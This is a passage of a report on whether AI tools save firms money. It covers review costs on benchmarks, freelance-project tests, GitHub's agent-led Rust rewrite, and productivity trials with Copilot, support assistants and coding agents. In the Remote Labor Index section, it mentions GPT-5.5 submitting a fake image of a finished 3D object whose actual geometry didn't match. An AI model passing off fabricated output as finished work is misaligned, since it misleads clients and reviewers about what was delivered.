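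All of these models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than those of December 2026. If tokens and manual work cost the same as with GPT-5, and an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, a model that succeeded 80% of the time would bring the average cost down to about $159. A perfect model would bring it down to about $87, a quarter of the human cost. To save more than that, the firm would have to review faster or less often.

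How much review a firm needs depends on how bad the failures are. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker, but rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic failures, about 3% of the sample, were mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost on 61% of tasks, roughly 18% of all its results were unusable. A firm that accepted any usable result would therefore have a success rate of about 82%, and its average cost would fall to about $151.

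Skipping the review would cut the cost to less than a dollar per task, but the firm would deliver about one task in 55 with a catastrophic mistake. If such a mistake cost $10,000 on average, the expected loss would be about $180 per task, more than the firm would save.

GDPval also makes delegation look easier than it is, because its tasks came with precise instructions already written. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The left side of the AI-first rule should therefore include time spent writing instructions as well as checking time, since the AI saves nothing if explaining a task takes as long as doing it.

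Epoch AI included more of that difficulty when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and had them gather context for themselves. In February 2026, a model failed every task that one Epoch researcher set. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for a larger collection of tasks, on which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. The score measures how much of a marking scheme the models satisfied, so it doesn't mean that 65% of their work was ready to use.

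### The Remote Labor Index

GPT-5 succeeded on 39% of GDPval's tasks in 2025 but on only 1.7% of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that appeared the same month. *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio, video games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, compared with five hours for GDPval's 220 tasks, and many require the AI to produce video or 3D models. The average price of a project was $633 and the median was $200.

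The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave each agent the client's brief and files. Three people then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators marked 46% of all the agents' submissions as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files.

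By July 2026, the top score was more than six times as high. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives these results:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

Part of the gain came from better software around the models. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for correction until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

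On an average $633 project, Fable's 16.1% chance of success is worth about $102. Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each judgement, or $11 at $60 an hour, so the client would come out ahead only if the AI bill were below about $90. If Fable used its full $150, a client who tried it on every project would lose an average of about $60 per project. An AI bill of this size matters, whereas GPT-5's bill of less than a dollar on a GDPval task did not. Running the best model has also tended to get more expensive.

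The true limit may be lower than $90, since agents may succeed more often on cheap projects. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth, or 1.2%. If Fable's successes followed the same pattern, the limit would fall to about $49 per project, including the cost of checking the work. Freelancers on these projects are also hard to undercut because they charge an average of only about $22 an hour.

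A client can do much better by choosing which projects to give the agents. The agents' successes in 2025 were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. For a $200 project with a $30 AI bill and $11 of checking, a 21% success rate is enough to save money. An agent may well exceed that rate in its best categories, even if its overall rate is lower.

Checking would probably take a real client longer than 11 minutes, because the evaluators had a finished professional version to compare against. Some failures are obvious, such as a file that won't open or an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but others are hard to spot. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D model could discover that the geometry didn't match.

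AI checkers don't solve the problem yet. The Center for AI Safety tried automated graders, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. Under the rule, a buyer who relied on such a grader would lower r but raise e.

### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

Some very large jobs are easier to check than a 3D model. In September 2026, the software company GitHub announced that AI agents had rewritten the runtime of its coding assistant, Copilot, which manages the assistant's sessions, tools and calls to models. The agents took about 14.5 weeks to move it from the programming language TypeScript to another, Rust, and produced more than 800,000 lines of code.

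The engineer in charge was Stephen Toub of Microsoft, which owns GitHub. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by his accounting, the tokens cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and the work took roughly three weeks of his time. Toub estimated that before agents, the same project would have taken a whole team a year or two.

The $120,000 covers only the tokens. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls true only in a narrow sense. Toub's colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the new code. Earlier work also helped, because GitHub could run the old runtime's tests on the new one. The bill also excludes the cost of maintaining 800,000 lines of code. Jovanović points out that no human has read all of them, and Toub's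 three weeks would have allowed him about half a second per line.

Toub himself estimated what the rewrite would have taken by hand. He is a senior engineer who knows the code, so his judgement is useful, but he also led the project and works for the company that sells Copilot. No second team did the rewrite by hand for comparison.

The AI would still have been cheaper if Toub's estimate of the human work was fairly far off. If the alternative was a team of five working for a year at $60 an hour, it would have cost $576,000. Using the AI cost about $187,000, made up of $120,000 in tokens, $7,200 for Toub's three weeks and, as a guess, $60,000 for 1,000 hours of his colleagues' time. On those figures, the AI would have been slightly cheaper even if Toub had overestimated the human work threefold.

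But GitHub might never have paid $576,000 for a manual rewrite. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), the company's own account, states in its summary that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If so, the realistic alternative was to keep the old runtime, and the project was worth whatever GitHub gains from the new one. In the company's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times faster in the standard setup and six to 21 times faster in an optional one. Whether that speed is worth $187,000 depends on how much computing it saves and how much users value it, not on the price of doing the work manually.

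The rewrite suited AI because the old program defined what the new one had to do, and automated tests could compare the two thoroughly at little cost. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, notes that the existing tests ran against the new code throughout the project. GitHub also replaced the runtime in 128 separate changes, which made faults easier to find and undo. In another large rewrite in 2026, agents moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. Willison (2026) considers Bun's existing test suite a crucial factor.

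Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss undocumented behaviour in the old system that customers may rely on. A firm with few tests would have to write more first, and that could cost more than the tokens.

### Which tasks pass

Giving a task to an AI first works best when the task is slow to do but quick to check thoroughly. The clearest example is moving well-tested software to a new programming language. Other examples are building a spreadsheet whose totals must match the accounts and designing a logo that the client can judge at a glance. The AI can be worth using for such work even if it often fails, because rejecting a failure costs little. A thorough check also makes the AI safe to use where mistakes are expensive, because few get through.

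A firm can skip most of the checking when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a model suggests 20 names for a product and 17 are useless, reading the list takes a minute and the bad names do no harm. First drafts that the writer already plans to rework also need little checking.

Much professional work resembles the tasks in GDPval, which take about a quarter as long to review as to do. To cost less than a person on such work, an AI needs a reasonable success rate, and the best models of 2025 already had one on well-specified tasks. Current models should do better, but Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that benchmark tasks like these are more self-contained than real jobs. A manager would learn more by trying a model on 20 of the firm's own past tasks and recording how often it succeeds and how long the checking takes.

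AI-first can't save money when a proper check takes as long as the work itself. If r equals H, the rule requires c + wH to be less than pwH, which is impossible even for a free model that never fails. A legal opinion comes close to this if the lawyer who signs it has to read every case cited and repeat the reasoning, and so does a medical diagnosis if the doctor has to examine the patient afresh. Mistakes in both are expensive, so it is risky to save time by checking less. A professional can still benefit by doing the work first and then using a model to look for errors. The AI bill is small, the professional has to check only the points the model flags, and catching one real mistake could save enough money to cover years of use.

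## How much time and quality do AI tools add in office work?

Many office workers use AI for parts of a task, such as drafting an email or summarising a meeting, and do the rest themselves. Researchers measure how much this helps by comparing people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. The best comparisons are randomised trials, which assign access to the tool by chance. Without random assignment, the AI group might do better only because more motivated or more capable people had signed up for it.

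### The first trials, in 2023

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and offered them money to do the work well. A random half could use ChatGPT, then a new product. On average, they took 40% less time than the others, and their work was 18% better. The gap between stronger and weaker workers also narrowed, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

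At that rate, someone who wrote all day could produce two-thirds more documents, but someone who spends a quarter of the week writing would save only a tenth of the week.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and advice on writing prompts. In an 18-part exercise on devising a product and bringing it to market, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored 40% higher, according to a summary of the paper by Business Data Solutions, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

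The other exercise was a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI, an average drop of 19 percentage points. If the tool saved a consultant an hour worth $60, the firm would still lose money on average if a wrong answer cost it more than about $315.

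The researchers deliberately designed this case to be a trap, so the result can't show how often real work contains one. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might solve the case. According to MIT Sloan, even highly skilled workers could not easily tell what the tool could and couldn't do, and that problem may last longer.

### Do stronger models help more?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models of different sizes and release dates. Their tasks included revising a financial report and evaluating contracts with suppliers. Each task paid $15, and the pay doubled if expert graders rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

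With AI, the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91, and basic pay per minute of work rose by 81%. The 81% figure probably overstates the typical time saving. The average task took about 26 minutes across all participants and 25 in the group without AI, which is hard to reconcile with AI users working nearly twice as fast. Averaging pay per minute gives great weight to people who finish very quickly, so a minority of participants could account for much of the gain.

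Newer models saved more time. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. This may overestimate the gain from better models, because Merali's calculation treats people with no AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having a model at all.

People's work got about the same grades whichever model they used, even though models trained with more computing power produced better results when they did the tasks alone. Merali suggests that users stop once the work seems good enough. If so, a firm that upgrades its staff to a frontier model may gain some speed but little quality, unless it also raises the standard it expects.

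The gains were much larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The increase in pay per minute on these multi-step tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. But participants could only exchange text with a chatbot. Agents that operate the software themselves should do better, so this result is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

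The largest collection of evidence points to a similar limit on what people add. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To put the results on a common scale, they divided the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.53 higher on this scale than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone.

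For 171 of the results, researchers had also tested the AI by itself. In these, people working with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a manager has to choose between a person and an AI before knowing which will do better. But it suggests that when the AI is the stronger of the two, adding a person can make the result worse. The firm might then do better to give the AI the whole task and have someone check its work, as in the AI-first rule. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a job, although the researchers caution that this may reflect other features of those studies.

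The individual results varied widely, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the studies probably used models much weaker than today's.

There is some evidence from legal work that newer tools can improve quality. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before answering. Both improved the overall quality of the work on most of the tasks tested.

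### Novices and experts in customer support

Customer support is easier to measure than most office work because companies already record how many problems each person solves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that suggested replies workers could send, edit or ignore. The rollout took place mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

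Managers decided who got the tool first, so the study was not randomised, apart from a small pilot. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results with the change among colleagues who did not have the tool yet. Workers solved about two problems an hour before the tool arrived. Access raised that rate by 15%, with no significant change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems solved.

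The gains varied widely between workers. The number of problems solved per hour rose by 36% among the fifth of workers with the weakest previous results, but did not rise among the top fifth, whose work declined slightly in quality. New staff with the tool did as well after two months as staff without it did after more than six.

A likely reason is that the developer trained the system to favour the replies of the company's best workers. Beginners could borrow those workers' methods, while the best workers were mostly shown what they already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the software broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

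A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a much smaller gain. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support workers in their first year on the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half of them had an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Access to the assistant shortened the average chat, which lasted almost eight minutes, by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

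The tool had less room to help at Alibaba. Chats at the American company took around 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. Alibaba's workers identified the problem in 36 seconds on average and already had a library of standard replies. They also used the AI's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant, rather than just having access to it, shortened chats by about 4%.

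Alibaba's best support workers got lower ratings when they used the tool, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Support workers handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the AI took longer to return to each customer. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba, which makes this unflattering result more credible. A manager could reasonably let the best staff switch the assistant off.

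In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained substantially more. But education still made a difference in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had narrowed the gap in performance on the task more than the gap in ability.

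In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Gains from the model depended on skill in questioning it and checking its answers, and participants with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would gain.

These findings are compatible with those from customer support. In both companies, suggestions appeared without anyone asking for them, so even a beginner could benefit. With an ordinary chatbot, the user has to know what to ask and when to doubt the reply. Anand and Idan found that giving participants maps of the subject's main concepts made their results less uneven, which suggests that firms can make up for some of the missing skill.

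### Microsoft Copilot in 66 companies

A laboratory trial usually gives people one task and a tool that suits it, whereas at work they have to find out for themselves which tasks the tool helps with. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the related criticism that randomised trials often lack realism because their settings are artificial.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, avoided this problem by tracking 7,137 employees of 66 large firms as they did their normal jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, each firm gave a randomly chosen half of its participants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook (email) and Teams (video meetings). The researchers then used Microsoft's own records to see how people spent their time over six months:

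| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change from having Copilot | Change from using it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Working in Word | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

People with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, in less time. They did not write noticeably more documents, but they finished co-written ones sooner. For regular users, the time from starting a co-written document to completing it fell by 73 hours, or about a quarter. The researchers suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, whereas shortening a meeting requires everyone to agree. In the companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), they add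 that better meeting notes may lead people to move more work into meetings instead of holding fewer.

The 1.3 hours is the better figure for a firm deciding whether to buy licences, because it averages over everyone who received a licence, including the 10% who never used it. The 3.6 hours applies to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. It is too high if occasional users also saved time, because the calculation attributes the whole gain to the regular users.

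Both figures may also overstate the time saved on email. Microsoft's records count an email session as lasting until 15 minutes after the person last opened a message. People with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, which added fewer of these 15-minute periods to their total. Some of the drop could therefore occur even if they spent just as long reading and writing. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they also reported that it had no clear effect on meetings, where people used it most.

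### Two British evaluations that seem to disagree

Two British government evaluations of Copilot seem to conflict. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), from the Government Digital Service, reported that users in a trial with 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity. The department took part in the larger trial, and its 1,000 staff used the same tool in the same three months of late 2024.

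The 26-minute figure comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, in which 7,115 users chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators counted the top range as 60 minutes and used the midpoint of each of the others. They had no comparison group and did not time anyone's work.

The department asked its staff to keep a diary for a week instead. For every task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if someone did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 36 minutes, and turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on image generation into a loss of half an hour.

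The department did not publish a daily total, but multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of such tasks in the 300 diaries gives a rough estimate. It comes to about 56 minutes per person per working day before the corrections and about 24 minutes after them. The two evaluations therefore agree closely on how much time users thought they saved. They differ because the department also asked whether the time had led to more or better work.

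The evaluation provides only weak evidence about productivity. The evaluators said productivity was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it. Colleagues without Copilot said they had noticed no improvement in the people who had it, but only six such colleagues took part. An evaluation this small could easily miss a real gain.

The reported savings of 24 and 26 minutes a day are also doubtful. Only about a third of licence holders replied in each case, and people who liked Copilot may have been more willing to reply. If those who didn't reply saved nothing, the averages would fall to about 8 and 9 minutes. Microsoft's records for the department show 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day. Each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach 26 minutes a day, which is plausible for a long report but not for an email.

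People can also misjudge how long a task would have taken without the tool. The department watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without, and an analyst who did not know which was which marked the results:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Quality with (out of 5) | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
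| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

In the diaries, staff said Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the people whom evaluators watched using it for this took longer and did worse. Evaluators watched so few people that differences in skill could explain any one of these results. But the large time saving on summaries matches the diaries, so it seems safe to conclude that the Copilot of 2024 was better with text than with spreadsheets. Even for text, the department's legal and policy staff found it less useful because their work depends on context and exact wording.

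### What the time is worth

If a month has 21 working days, or 4.2 weeks, and an hour of work is again worth $60, the 1.3 hours a week in Dillon and colleagues' trial come to about 5.5 hours a month, worth $328. The 26 minutes a day in the British survey come to 9.1 hours a month, worth $546. Microsoft's list price for a Copilot licence at the time of the trials was $30 a month.

At those rates the licence costs far less than the time it saves, but not all of that time went back into work. Some of the department's staff told interviewers that they had moved on to more strategic work, while others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk. The last column shows how much of the saved time would have to go into equally valuable work to cover the licence:

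| Result | Hours saved per month | Value | Share needed to cover $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial in 66 firms, email only | 5.5 | $328 | 9% |
| British survey, as reported | 9.1 | $546 | 5% |
| British survey, if people who did not reply saved nothing | 3.2 | $194 | 15% |

Even the most cautious row leaves a wide margin, so a $30 assistant is probably a good purchase for people who handle a lot of email and documents. A more expensive tool has a thinner margin. If a $200 plan saved the same 5.5 hours a month, the worker would have to use 61% of that time productively for the plan to cover its price.

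The value of a productivity gain depends on wages as well as hours saved. Suppose a support worker costs $10 an hour and works 160 hours a month. The 15% gain at the American software company would equal 24 extra hours of work, worth about $240. The gain would be worth about $580 for the weakest fifth of workers and nothing for the best fifth. Alibaba's 1.1% gain would be worth about $18 a month, less than a $30 licence, even if every second saved on a chat went into useful work.

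## Do AI coding tools make programmers more productive?

Programming accounts for much of the heaviest spending on AI, so whether the largest bills are worth paying depends mainly on how much the tools help programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company where average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets and that an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens.

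The top user on that dashboard averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) quote Fortune's estimate that this usage could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The real bill was probably much smaller, because most of an agent's tokens are cached.

Programmers save their changes in units called commits and submit them as pull requests for colleagues to approve. Companies log both automatically, so researchers can count them for thousands of people. Much of the disagreement about coding tools arises because these counts don't show whether the changes were worth making.

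### The first trials

In 2023, Peng and colleagues published a trial in which programmers built a basic web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code, finished 55.8% faster. Such a simple task poorly represents most programming, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs.

Cui and colleagues ran trials with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis that put the gain from Copilot at 13% to 22% at Microsoft but only 8% or 9% at Accenture. Junior developers gained most. Senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

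### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, studied such experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 people who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, averaging about two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

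The developers described each task before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one task into three. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
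| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the tasks done with AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that.

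The programmers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, even though they recorded their own hours. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

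Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Finally, the developers overestimated how much AI would help, so they probably used it on tasks where it didn't.

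With AI, developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so judging the tools by lines of code would have shown a large gain.

The trial was small and used models far weaker than those of December 2026, so the 19% figure is poor evidence about current tools. The misjudgement matters more today because many claims about coding agents still come from users' impressions.

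### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Trial | Effect of AI on the time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
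| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI probably saved time, and that the true savings were larger than these figures, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Developers who joined the trial had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to join on those terms. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

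Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 70% on the other four, an average saving of 34%. If the developer leaves those four out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The refusals don't prove that the study missed large time savings. Developers chose which tasks to hold back based on how much they expected AI to help, and in the first trial those expectations were badly wrong. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason to decline. Agents made the hours harder to record, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement and is redesigning the study.

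### Speed and value

Even a perfect measurement of time saved wouldn't show how much more useful work a developer does. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents, and the engineer still divides the day equally between the two, the output becomes four documents and eight pull requests.

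With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. It is 41% if value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, so that each extra pull request adds less value unless the number of documents rises in proportion.

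These measures differ more when AI makes one kind of work much faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the old mix of tasks gets done 67% faster, the new mix gets done 200% faster, and value rises by 124%.

The gap is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, like the shopkeeper's stock-tracking program in the opening section. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". A developer who builds a data dashboard in half an hour instead of ten hours is 20 times faster, but gains only half an hour if the dashboard was worth an hour's work.

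METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. More than a third were academics and PhD students, and 87 were software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

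METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both had overstated it. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. (The survey also asked what people would accept for giving up their AI tools, but METR considers those answers weak evidence.)

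Transcripts of agents' work avoid some of these problems. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time was 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the staff member. The person with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once, while the others ran little more than one on average.

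METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. The judge tended to overestimate how long people would take, and the transcripts leave out work done without an agent. Someone who is four times as fast for half of the day and no faster for the rest does 2.5 times as much work overall. The transcripts also include much work that people would not have done without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

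Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced more than an engineer without AI could have done in 24 hours. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only about two days out of 101, and it fell below 1% in the following quarter. The rise in 2026 is clearer, although for the typical pull request, the highest of the AI judges' three estimates of the hours was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI calls its result an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

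Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how far a large increase in code might raise the value of research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model,

gain in output = (increase in code)<sup>share of time spent coding</sup>.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, writing eight times as much code multiplies their output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and output rises about 2.1-fold. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5-fold. Some colleagues at METR disagree, and the model assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. Even so, useful output rises much less than the amount of code.

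### More code and a longer queue for review

Code has to pass through review, testing and release before anyone can use it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the whole process at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. The table separates agents from assistants, which mainly suggest code.

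| Change after a firm adopts the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change |

For assistants, only the increase in commits was statistically clear. For agents, all three increases in code were statistically clear, but the increase in finished work was too small to distinguish from chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, though a smaller gain that many firms would welcome is still possible. These figures are averages for whole firms, including developers who didn't use the tools.

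Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, more of the code needed changes and reviews took longer, by 49% according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French press report on the study. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar gap in a study where developers with AI wrote much more code but did not increase their releases of new software as much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

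The company that He and colleagues studied overcame the review problem by changing who reviewed the code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
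| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

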